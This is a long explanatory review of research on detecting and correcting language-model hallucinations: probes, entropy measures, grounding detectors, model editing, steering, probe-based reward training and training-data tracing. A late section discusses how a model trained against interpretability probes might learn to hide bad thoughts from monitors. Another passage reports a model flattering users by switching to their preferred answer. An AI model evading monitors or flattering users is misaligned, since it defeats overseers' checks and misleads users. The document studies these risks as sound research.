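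Claude 4 Sonnet then used web search to label each name, date, place or citation in the answers as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinations. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. When the researchers planted 904 errors in passages from Wikipedia, Claude caught 81% of the errors but also rejected 16% of the unchanged details. Some of the probe's apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes in the labels.

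The probe gives every token a score, and a detail's score is the highest among its tokens. Training gradually shifts toward judging the probe only by that highest score, because often only part of a phrase is wrong, such as the last two digits in "born in 2002". The researchers also trained a stronger version, called a LoRA probe, by making small adjustments to the model's weights while training the probe.

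They compared both with measures of uncertainty. Token entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Semantic entropy instead compares whole answers. The model answers the same question several times, and a program groups answers with the same meaning. If a share P(c) of the probability falls in group c, the semantic entropy is

−Σ P(c) log P(c)

The value is zero when ten answers all name Paris in different words, and high when they name ten different cities. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B.

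| Method | Long answers (AUC) | Long answers (recall at 10% false positives) | Medical answers (AUC) | Trivia (AUC) | Mathematics (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The probes had not been trained on the medical or mathematical problems, so they had learned something more general than a list of invented names. Their advantage was clearest in long answers, but on trivia with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, token entropy (0.94) did slightly better than the linear probe (0.92).

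Probes trained only on long answers did nearly as well on trivia as probes trained on trivia. But on long answers, probes trained on trivia had an AUC about 0.10 lower than those trained on long answers, however many examples they were trained on. Developers therefore can't avoid the expensive labelling of long answers by training on short questions.

Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to stop the model and replace its answer with "I don't know" when a score got too high. On SimpleQA, this made the remaining answers more reliable, but a meaningful reduction in hallucinations also eliminated about half the correct answers. They don't yet consider the probes reliable enough for real products. The method also isn't designed to catch false relationships between real people or things, such as a claim that two real people married when they didn't.

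### Simple and complex designs

Many researchers have tried to improve on the linear probe with more elaborate classifiers. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) compared a linear probe with twelve more complex designs, using three models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters and three datasets that supply both true and false answers. The linear probe, trained with a strong penalty on large weights, had an average AUC of 0.952, and none of the more complex designs did better. Averaging probes from five neighbouring layers raised the average AUC only to 0.954.

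The proposed explanation is that false and true answers have different average activations, and most of the signal lies along the direction between the two averages. Scoring answers by their position along this direction gave an AUC of 0.834, and removing the direction reduced a probe to chance. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a linear probe has to fail without a difference in averages. Better evidence is that a small neural network, which can use more complicated patterns, came within 0.002 of the linear probe in every test.

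These results are all for answers that came with the datasets. In a pilot with 817 TruthfulQA questions, the direction learned from supplied answers had an AUC of 0.477 on answers the model wrote itself, no better than guessing, so the score of 0.952 is a poor guide to how well a probe would work in a chatbot. A probe trained on the model's own answers might do much better, as the probes of Obeso and colleagues did.

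### Answers that depart from a supplied text

Researchers can also use a probe to look for statements that a given document doesn't support. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) gave a source and a summary to a separate "observer" model and trained a linear probe on its activations at the final full stop. The method works even when the summary comes from a commercial model whose activations are secret.

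The scores here are F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). On two sets of news summaries, the probe scored 0.97 and 0.99, and a probe trained on one set did almost as well on the other. On stories with a logical contradiction, such as a bald man going for a haircut, the probe scored 0.75, or 0.84 with a larger observer. The news scores are probably too optimistic, because a GPT-4.1 model inserted the errors on request, and such errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones.

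This probe may partly separate new material from repeated material. When O'Neill and colleagues ran it on a million passages of unrelated text, highly repetitive passages scored lowest. Pushing a model's activations away from the "hallucination" direction made 84% of its summaries repetitive. New material is a reasonable clue to hallucination in a summary, but a poor one when a correct answer has to be in new words.

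*Grounding Probes* (2026) used RAGTruth, a collection of answers from several models in which people marked the unsupported parts. The AUC of a probe trained on an observer model's activations fell by only about 0.02 when the training data excluded answers by the model being tested. But the training and test answers were labelled under the same rules, so the probe may have learned those rules rather than how to recognize support in general.

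Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a detector called RAGLens from features instead of raw activations. For each feature, it records the highest activation anywhere in the answer. It then keeps the features that are most informative about the labels and adds up their effects:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + …

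Here z₁, z₂ and so on are the recorded activations, and each f is a curve learned from the data. Because the effects add up, a user can see which feature triggered the warning and at which word. One feature in Llama 3.1 8B was active for unsupported numbers and times, such as "at the age of 34" when the source gave no age.

With Llama 2 7B, RAGLens had an AUC of 0.84 on RAGTruth, compared with 0.75 for the best earlier method. Xiong and colleagues showed the model which words RAGLens had flagged and asked it to revise its answers. In a sample of 45, human judges found hallucinations in 71% of the original answers and 56% of the revised ones.

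Scores on RAGTruth should be interpreted cautiously because a detector can score well just by recognizing the type of task, as Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) show in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. Some of the tasks require a model to turn structured data into prose, and Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its answers to those, compared with about half of its other answers. A rule that flagged all the answers to those tasks and no others had an AUC of 0.71, about the same as a detector of Azaria and Mitchell's type.

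RAGLens does better than this shortcut alone would. It scored 0.82 to 0.88 when trained and tested within a single type of task, where the shortcut can't help. But it scored only 0.54 when trained on the data tasks and tested on summaries.

### Familiarity or truth

A probe that separates true from false answers may be detecting something that usually accompanies truth rather than truth itself. The main candidate is familiarity, since models mostly get familiar subjects right and guess about obscure ones. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* by separating two kinds of error.

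A model with no information about Brenda Johnston might guess that she was born in Portland. It might also say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago instead of Honolulu, because his name and Chicago often appear together. To tell these two kinds of error apart, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the name to the answer. They counted an error as a false association if this changed the model's predictions more than it did for an average correct answer, and as a guess otherwise. They then trained detectors to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table shows the detectors' AUC for Llama 3 8B.

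| What the detector uses | Guesses | False associations |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Activations at the last word | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the name | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views alone detected guesses almost as well as the probes did, which strongly suggests that much of the signal probes usually pick up is familiarity. This explanation also fits the recognition features that Ferrando and colleagues found. On false associations, the probes were still somewhat informative, but far too weak to rely on.

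False associations made up 16% of all errors in this experiment but were concentrated among well-known subjects. They accounted for about 29% of errors in the most popular group and about 1% in the least popular. A user who asks mainly about famous people and places would therefore get less help from a probe than its overall score suggests. The sorting method somewhat sharpens the contrast because it selects the errors that internally resemble correct recall.

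Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe on each of five models and tested it on text written by the other four. The AUC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own text, which they take as evidence of general signs of factuality. The result also means that the probes don't depend on a signal of fabrication found only in the model that wrote the text, since they work nearly as well when another model reads it. All the probes did worse on text from larger models, presumably because a small model can't distinguish an invented name from a real one it has never learned.

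A falsehood that a model learned as fact should be the hardest kind for a probe to detect. The closest case these studies measured is false associations. Lee and colleagues' probes scored about 0.94 on TruthfulQA, which is built around popular misconceptions, and this is a possible counterexample. But models have usually read corrections to those misconceptions too, so the result is weak evidence about falsehoods that no training document corrects.

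### Beyond the training examples

Probes can fail when a statement changes only slightly. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect from the fourth layer onward. On negated versions of the same statements, probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUC of about 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement as truer than the true ones. These probes had presumably learned whether the words belonged together, regardless of the "not". Probes in the middle layers handled negation well, so this failure is avoidable.

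Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered statements with typos, unusual word order or translation into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on the altered text, so any drop in accuracy had to come from the activations and not from using a probe trained on the original text. The less a statement resembled the model's ordinary training text, the worse the probes separated true from false. This happened in all four model families they tested, even for questions that the model answered correctly.

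Detectors can do worse when the subject changes. Dubanowska and colleagues trained five kinds of detector on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about given passages. All five had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.55. In a similar test, RAGLens scored 0.80 when trained on RAGTruth and tested on a different set of summaries, but only 0.53 when trained on those summaries and tested on RAGTruth. Xiong and colleagues attribute the difference to RAGTruth's greater variety.

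Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) offer the best reply to these criticisms in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They argue that a model has both general and subject-specific directions for truth, and that a probe trained on one subject picks up a mixture of the two. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, such as definitions, facts about the world or events in fiction, worked well on the other four.

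The same probes failed on flattery. The researchers recorded the model's answer to a science question, then asked it again as a user who claimed relevant expertise and preferred a different answer. When the model switched to the user's answer, the probes detected it barely better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.55. A probe trained on every kind of example did well on all of them, including flattery. So a general direction exists, but finding it required examples of flattery, and developers can't collect examples of errors nobody has thought of.

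Ying and colleagues also explain why some comparisons between probes are misleading. Researchers often measure how similar two probes' weights, w and v, are by the cosine of the angle between them. A better measure is

wᵀΣv / (√(wᵀΣw) · √(vᵀΣv))

where Σ describes how much the activations actually vary in each direction. This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Lee and colleagues found an ordinary cosine of only about 0.12 between the directions for their three datasets, which may therefore exaggerate how unrelated they are.

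Two other studies give mixed support. *HACK* (2025) examined errors that models make despite having the right knowledge. Probes trained under one style of prompt lost less than 5% under another, so not every signal depends on missing knowledge. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on the first answer in a conversation and tracked the probe's reading after the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the reading moved with whichever answer the model kept. If a user talks a model out of a correct answer, such a probe may start to favour the wrong one.

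### Asking the model or sampling it

An alternative to using a probe is to ask the model whether a statement is true. Haller and colleagues found that this worked about as well as a probe on unaltered statements, with an AUC of at least 0.96 for both methods in Llama 3.1 8B. As the wording became less usual, performance fell faster for asking than for the probe. In Lee and colleagues' tests, asking the model scored only 0.66 on average, although it reached 0.81 on one of the three datasets.

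How well a model judges statements also depends on how it is asked. When Xiong and colleagues had Llama 2 13B reason in writing about whether answers matched their sources, it did no better than guessing. In a separate comparison on RAGTruth, the probability that the same model assigned to "true" had an AUC of 0.85, close to RAGLens's 0.90. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and current models are much better judges, so these gaps may not apply to them.

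Sampling a model several times needs no access to its activations, but each extra sample takes as much computation as another answer. Repeated sampling also can't catch an error the model makes every time. According to *Confidently Wrong* (2026), earlier work had argued that uncertainty measures mostly miss the errors a model makes with high certainty.

Most studies compare probes with one such method at a time. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) combined the methods. They first trained a classifier on everything visible from outside the model: the prompt, the answer's text, its token probabilities, agreement between repeated samples and the model's stated confidence. They then added activations and measured how much the AUC improved.

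With Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was 0.004 when the model had to recall identifiers from catalogues of cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. The recall test left little room for any method to help, because the classifier could learn from its training labels which identifiers are fake. With Qwen2.5-7B, the identifier alone gave an AUC of 0.98. A classifier could not memorize a newly invented court case in this way. The multiple-choice result is a fairer estimate, and it suggests that activations contain a little information that the output lacks.

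The outside signals in that comparison require several samples of every answer, while a probe needs only the answer the model is already writing. A probe may therefore be the only practical option for a developer checking millions of long answers as they appear. Someone checking a single important answer can sample the model repeatedly, though looking up the source would probably work better.

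## Using internal signals to correct a model

To correct false claims rather than just flag them, researchers have tried rewriting facts in a model's weights, steering the model toward truthful answers while it runs, and using probes to reward it for correcting itself. The last approach has produced the largest measured reduction in false claims in long answers, 58% in one small model, but only about a sixth of that reduction comes from the model itself becoming more accurate.

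### Rewriting one fact in the weights

Suppose a model names the wrong husband for the photographer Grete Stern, who was married to Horacio Coppola. Model editing is meant to change just enough of the weights to correct that answer and leave everything else alone. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced the best-known method, ROME (rank-one model editing).

ROME's designers first used a method called causal tracing to look for where a model stores a fact. The researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and adds random noise to the numbers that represent the name. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 92% to 0.1%. The researcher then restores the original activations in one part of the model at a time and checks where this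 raises the probability of "Seattle" again. On average, the parts that mattered most for recalling a fact were in the earlier and middle layers, at the last word of the name.

Each layer contains a matrix W that works a little like a lookup table. It takes a list of numbers k, the key, and returns another list Wk, the value. As *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains, ROME records the key k\* that the model computes at the end of the name. It then searches for a value v\* that would make the model give the new answer, and adds a matrix Δ to W so that the key k\* produces that value. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) writes this matrix as a column of numbers, u, times a row, r:

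Δ = u rᵀ

For the edit to work exactly, u has to equal (v\* − Wk\*)/(r·k\*), because then

(W + Δ)k\* = Wk\* + u(r·k\*) = v\*

The edit changes the output for any other key k by u(r·k). ROME therefore uses statistics from a large body of text to choose an r that keeps r·k small for typical keys. MEMIT, its 2023 successor, spreads the change over several layers and can make many edits at once.

### Edits that reach too little and too much

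A good edit to a fact in a model should also change the answers that depend on that fact. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives the example of editing the name of the musician Prince's sibling. The model should then also change its answers about the sibling's profession and about the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, since Prince founded the label. It should not change its answer about Prince's mother.

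Edits have done badly on such tests. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an earlier study in which methods that change the weights passed fewer than half of the tests, while methods that put the new fact in the prompt did better. *SUIT* (2025) tried three editing methods on 100 facts about well-known subjects. On questions like the one about the sibling's profession, MEMIT was right 26% of the time, and the two newer methods were right 48% and 50% of the time. On questions like the one about Paisley Park Records, all three scored zero.

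Edits also change answers to questions they should not affect. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, edited three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and then asked them other questions about the same subject. After a MEMIT edit, the models rated the newly inserted answer above the correct one in 70–75% of cases, up from 2–6% before editing.

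The update rule helps explain this. In a sentence that begins with "Grete Stern", the model computes the key before it processes the rest, so the key is the same whether the sentence goes on to mention her husband or her birthplace. The edit adds the same pattern in both cases, which makes the model more likely to output "Horacio Coppola".

Careless engineering is also part of the problem. Most of these methods search for v\* with a large step size inherited from ROME, which produces activations far outside the model's normal range. When Ye and colleagues cut the step size from 0.5 to 0.01, MEMIT did better on every measure than a redesigned version with three sets of extra constraints against spillover.

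Ye and colleagues also found that edits reach implied facts more often than earlier tests suggested. Those tests made the model continue a sentence such as "The profession of the sibling of Prince is", which requires it to combine two facts before writing a word. When they asked similar questions in an ordinary chat, the models usually worked through them in steps. A ROME-edited Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.8 out of 100, up from 6.4 before the edit. About 57% of its answers got full marks and 24% got none, so the model tended either to use the new fact fully or to ignore it.

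This removes one of the main objections to editing, at least for models that reason well. But the same edited model preferred the inserted answer on 67% of other questions about the subject. Ye and colleagues measured this spillover only with sentence continuations, so it may be smaller in chat.

### What happens after a thousand edits

Most early papers reported that nearly every edit succeeded. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods on questions that the models had got wrong. About 96% of edits succeeded under the usual evaluation, but 38.5% did in a preliminary test on Llama 2 7B with ordinary question answering.

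The usual evaluation had helped the model a lot by supplying the correct previous words while the model was writing the answer and by cutting the answer off at the right length. Without the cut-off, one edited model correctly said that April Fools' Day falls on April 1st and then added that this "ends at noon on April 2nd". Another named the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics and then kept repeating his name.

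A developer would also need to make many edits to the same model. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B after 1,000 successive edits. The last two methods store new facts in added components instead of changing the original weights.

| Method | Right after a single edit | Right after 1,000 edits | Unrelated answers intact after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 58.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 55.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
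| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 61.1% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
| WISE | 21.6% | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| GRACE | 1.2% | 1.5% | 100% |

ROME and MEMIT essentially destroyed the model. Fine-tuning kept about half of the new facts but lost most of the old ones, and GRACE protected the old facts but hardly taught the model anything new. MEMIT did better when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch, but fewer than 30% of them succeeded on Llama 3 8B.

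One cause is that later edits disturb earlier ones. When Yang and colleagues made 100 edits in five batches, accuracy on the first batch fell sharply as they added the other four. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) found that the interference is much worse when two edits concern the same subject. This fits the update rule, because edits to the same subject use nearly the same key.

Newer methods hold up better after many edits. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that its method, which replays earlier edits during later ones, still works after 5,000 edits and damages the model less. Fixing one small model's mistakes on one test would take about that many edits, because Llama 3.1 8B fails to answer roughly 4,000 of the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA.

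Even with a perfect method for editing a model, developers would still have to do the hardest part, which is finding out that the model is wrong and what the right answer is. Once they know both, it is usually easier to put the fact in a database and let the model look it up.

### Editing without finding the fact

ROME is often cited as a success for interpretability because its designers located facts in the model and then changed them there. Editing worked best at the last word of the subject's name, and generalisation peaked in the middle layers. The designers took these results as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

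Hase and colleagues checked this for individual facts instead of on average. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and found that many seemed to lie outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit. ROME could still change those facts. Its average success was above 96% at every layer they tried except the last. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing had located there (a correlation of −0.13).

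The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%. So a developer choosing where to edit should pick a layer that works well in general and ignore the tracing.

Causal tracing may still correctly locate information. A strong enough change in one layer can probably override what the others contribute, even if the information is elsewhere. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence for an explanation of how the model recalled the fact. The same caution applies to the steering experiments on recognition features, which also needed very large changes.

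### Steering toward truthful answers

Steering corrects a model without changing its weights. In 2023, Li, Patel and colleagues introduced a version called inference-time intervention. They used probes to find the attention heads whose output best separated true from false answers, then shifted the output of those heads in the "true" direction at every word. On TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, this raised the truthfulness score of Alpaca, an early chat model based on Llama, from 32.5% to 65.1%. They also found that stronger steering made the answers less helpful.

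Some side effects are to be expected from how steering works. It replaces the activations h with

h′ = h + αd

where d is the chosen direction and α sets the strength. A probe with weights w then reads w·h + α(w·d), which is higher by the same amount for every answer, true or false. Later layers respond to the shift in more complicated ways, but the shift itself carries no information about which answers need correcting. It also can't supply a missing fact.

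Researchers can also suppress a concept linked to hallucination by removing its direction from the activations. If d has length 1, this gives

h′ = h − (d·h)d

The reading along d is now zero for every answer, so any information it held about whether an answer was true or false is also lost.

The steering experiments described earlier had similar side effects, including blanket refusals and repetitive summaries. Few people would want to read a repetitive summary, even though it may well contain fewer false statements.

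A more selective approach is to act only where a probe finds a problem. The model can learn to respond sensibly to the warning.

### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

In February 2026, Goodfire published a method for teaching it. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used four probes to train Gemma 3 12B, which has 12 billion parameters. The first two find errors in an answer:

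- A localisation probe marks which words make up each factual claim.
- A classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is false, and flags it if this is at least 70%.

The model then receives the flagged claim in a separate prompt and chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct it. It writes a short passage carrying out that choice, usually starting with something like "actually, let me check that". The other two probes score the result, one for corrections and one for retractions, and provide most of the reward in training.

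All four probes were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemma wrote about 77,000 long answers to questions from LongFact++, and Gemini extracted nearly 5 million claims from them and checked each one twice with web search. It found support for 65% of the claims and no support for 23%. For the rest, it had too little information or gave conflicting verdicts.

Before training, Gemma was bad at repairing its own mistakes. When told that someone had flagged an unsupported claim, it maintained the claim 39% of the time, tried to correct it 48% of the time, and tried to retract it 13% of the time. Only 15% of the attempted corrections succeeded, compared with 69% of the retractions.

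Since retracting is easier than correcting, a model rewarded equally for both would probably retract nearly everything. Prasad and colleagues therefore made retractions worth less. If a probe gives a retraction a probability p of being good, the reward is

0.65 × (p − λ)

with p − λ kept between 0.1 and 0.95. After each step, λ changes by 0.2 times the difference between the actual share of retractions and a target of 40%. Too many retractions therefore make the next ones less rewarding. A specific correction can earn up to 0.95. Gemma itself also checks each passage, and an unreadable or vague one earns nothing or a small penalty.

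During training, the model wrote 32 passages for every flagged claim. After 60 of the 360 training steps, it was properly retracting about half of the flagged false claims but fixing fewer than 3%. By the end, it fixed about 17% and retracted 36% on its first attempt.

The probes are also useful after training. For each flagged claim, the finished system writes 32 candidate passages, takes the most common choice among correcting, retracting and maintaining the claim, and inserts the passage with the highest probe score. The model then continues the answer.

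### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues tested the system on 999 new questions about people, medicine, law and scholarly references. The table shows the number of false claims per answer, averaged over three runs.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Contribution to the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| After training, with no corrections inserted | 15.8 | 10 points |
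| With corrections inserted in the running text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After allowing for claims fixed or retracted | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the first 10 points come from a more accurate model. The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, so those points don't come from making fewer claims.

The largest part of the reduction in false claims comes from inserting corrections into the answer while the model is still writing it. Because the model continues from text that includes the correction, it doesn't build on the mistake and seems to become more careful in general. It makes slightly fewer claims, about 59 per answer, and the share that are false falls from 25% to 16%.

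Much of this effect occurs without the training. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's shorter account of the work, reports that inserting the untrained model's corrections already gives a reduction of 24.9 points. Including the claims it repairs brings the untrained system to about 31%. So the probes and interruptions account for just over half of the 58%, and reinforcement learning accounts for the rest.

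Ordinary fine-tuning on the same corrections and retractions worked less well. It reached 39.4% with the probes and inserted corrections, but the fine-tuned model by itself hallucinated as much as before. This comparison comes from a single run.

### What happens to a false claim

The last 13 points are what most people would think of as correcting hallucinations. The classification probe catches 56% of the false claims in the finished answers. The model fixes 22% of those, retracts 36% and mishandles 42%. The share of all false claims that it resolves is therefore

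0.56 × (0.22 + 0.36) = 0.32

or about a third. Out of 100 false claims, the probe misses 44, the model fixes 12 and retracts 20, and the remaining 24 get a faulty correction or retraction.

In one successful correction, the model had described a "Return Procedure" for Annex A wastes under the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, then said that no such procedure existed and explained what the convention does. In another answer, it said that the European Commission had blocked a merger between Siemens and Alstom in 2005. It retracted this but couldn't supply the right year, 2019.

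A failed retraction can be worse than the original error. The model invented a businessman for *Eisner v. Macomber*, a famous US tax case. When the probe flagged the claim, the model wrote that the case didn't seem to exist. In about 3% of answers, a mistake like this derailed the rest of the answer. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model wrote halfway through that it didn't know the case, then kept discussing it and retracting earlier claims.

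The probe also wrongly flags about 0.9 true claims per answer. Gemma maintained 29–44% of these claims before training and essentially none afterwards. This is unsurprising, since the reward scheme never rewards maintaining a claim. The system resolves about 3.1 false claims per answer but spoils 0.9 true ones, so the net gain from this step is only 2.2.

That trade would get worse in a more accurate model. The probe wrongly flags about 1.8% of the claims that Gemini didn't judge false. If the rates stayed the same, and π is the share of claims that are false, repairs would outnumber new errors only when

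0.56 × 0.58 × π > 0.018 × (1 − π)

which requires π to be above about 5%. Gemma is well above that. A leading model with search might not be, and its developer would have to raise the threshold for flagging or reward the model for defending true claims.

The format would also annoy some readers. The system leaves the false claim in place and adds the correction after it, so an average answer contains about six interruptions. For a legal memo, it would be better to use the flags to rewrite the answer before anyone sees it.

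### Cheaper rewards and their side effects

Probes make the training much cheaper. Prasad and colleagues estimate that grading the first 300 steps with Gemini would have cost at least $344,064, based on 32,768 passages per step and 3.5 cents per web search. Computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,818 in rented hardware, one-ninetieth as much.

The smaller figure leaves out the cost of the labels used to train the probes. Gemini checked the 5 million claims in batches of ten, twice each, and then graded about 660,000 corrections and retractions. At one paid search per request, this labeling would cost very roughly $58,000. With that included, the saving for a single training run is closer to a factor of five or six. Later runs could reuse the same probes, as could anyone monitoring the finished model.

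The probes were also better than the model at identifying successful corrections. Prasad and colleagues had the untrained Gemma write up to 256 passages for each flagged claim. A passage chosen at random resolved the error 17% of the time, compared with 22% when Gemma's own ratings were used to choose and 34% when the probes were used. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's own ratings made the model hallucinate more. This is some of the best evidence that activations contain useful information about errors that the model doesn't express, although the probes also had the benefit of Gemini's labels.

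Goodfire says the training caused no degradation on standard benchmarks. Most of the ten scores stayed within about a point of the original, but MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so chance would rarely produce a drop that large. The other scores are only moderately reassuring, because the test setup seems to underestimate both models. The original Gemma scored 23% in this setup on a set of mathematics problems for which Google reports 84%.

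Gemini also did a blind comparison of answers from the two models and chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Those answers had no corrections inserted, so the comparison doesn't show how readers would judge answers interrupted by corrections.

### One model and one grader

Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the training data and then graded the final results with the same instructions. If it tends to reject true but obscure claims, the probes will have learned to reject them too, and these errors will count as successes in the evaluation. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 of its verdicts by hand but don't report how often they disagreed with the model. A different grader, or people working from primary sources, would provide a much better test.

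The results also come from one fairly small model and one kind of request. Every question asked for a long answer full of names, dates and citations, where probes do best. Probes are weaker on false associations about famous subjects. The probe missed 44% of false claims, and it isn't known how many of those were of this kind.

No one appears to have replicated the experiment independently or published a version on a larger model. I expect the benefit of interrupting a bad answer to carry over to other models more easily than the exact percentages.

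### Whether training on a probe spoils it

The method also revived an older dispute over training on interpretability tools, which some AI safety researchers call "the most forbidden technique". *goodfire and training on interpretability* describes the standard worry that if developers penalise bad thoughts they detect in a model's activations, the model will learn to have the same thoughts in a form the detector misses.

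Suppose training adjusts the model's weights directly to lower a probe's score, σ(w·h + b). The easiest way to do that may be to move h slightly in the direction opposite to w, which leaves the answer unchanged. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* acknowledges that naive versions of the idea fail in this way.

The company addresses this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes the trained model's text, so the trained model can affect the score only by writing something different. It might still learn wording that scores well without fixing errors. But Gemini, which wasn't used to compute the reward, also judged that the model was resolving far more of its flagged errors by the end of training, so most of the improvement didn't come from such wording.

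The probes also kept working on the trained model's activations. The classification probe caught 62% of false claims before training and 61% afterwards. This is a fairly weak test, since the training never rewarded the model for evading that probe. The two reward probes are more relevant, and they selected equally good passages whether they were run on the trained model or the frozen copy. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer training could change this.

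*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends this kind of work more generally. It argues that all training applies pressure to some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that experiments are needed to find out whether internal measures are more fragile than others. It considers a frozen probe less worrying than one that developers retrain every hundred steps or so. A new probe can probably still read a model trained against a frozen one, whereas repeatedly retraining the probe may teach the model to be unreadable by any probe.

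Critics who replied to the post mainly worried about losing an independent check. When a developer trains only on behaviour, the activations can still reveal a problem that the behaviour hides. Once the activations are also used for training, a clean reading could mean either that the problem is gone or that the tools can no longer detect it. One critic added that companies will tend to assume the problem is gone unless someone proves it is still there. Goodfire proposes using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing, but this would help only if the second set can detect what the first missed, which no one has yet shown.

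The critics' argument seems stronger for deception than for factual errors. If a model is hiding its intentions, its activations may be the only evidence. But anyone can check a date against a reliable source, and Prasad and colleagues would have noticed a spoiled probe when its results stopped matching Gemini's searches. Training against a hallucination probe could still disturb the signals that other probes rely on, such as probes for lying, and Prasad and colleagues didn't test for that.

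## Tracing answers to their sources, and models built to be readable

Making a model's logic visible doesn't by itself make its answers more accurate. Someone has to act on what they see. A developer might remove the false documents behind an error, or a user might spot a bad argument and reject the answer. Both have happened in experiments. But tracing an answer often turns up no false document, and an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

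### Matching exact text

The most direct way to trace an answer is to search the training text for the same words. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) offers a tool that does this for its OLMo models, whose training text is public. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

The tool first finds the longest passages in the answer that also appear word for word in the training text. To select the most distinctive ones, it multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each passage and keeps the passages with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It then fetches up to ten documents for each passage. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that favours documents sharing many words with the query, especially rare words.

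The search is fast because Ai2 has sorted every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. The search took 4.46 seconds on average across 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens.

In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". The tool highlighted the phrase and showed documents containing it, so a user could open the original web page and judge how reliable it was. But Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused or supports the answer. The words "was born in Portland" might match many pages, all about other people.

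Exact matching also misses documents that state the same thing differently. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace did much worse than the paper's own method because every new name interrupted the match. This limitation is serious for facts. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models learn a fact best from many different wordings, so an answer may not match any of them exactly.

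### Estimating which documents changed the answer

Influence methods estimate how an answer would change if the developer had left a particular document out of the training text. Retraining a large model once for every document would take too much computation, so these methods estimate the change from the finished model.

Let L(z) be the loss on a training document z, which measures how badly the model predicts it. The gradient ∇L(z) is a list of how much that loss would rise if each weight rose slightly. With n training documents, leaving out z would shift the weights by about

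(1/n) · H⁻¹∇L(z)

where H, the Hessian, describes how the average loss curves as the weights change. The loss on an answer q would then change by about

(1/n) · ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

If this number is positive, leaving out the document would make the answer less likely, so the document helped to produce it. Researchers usually drop the factor 1/n, which is the same for every document.

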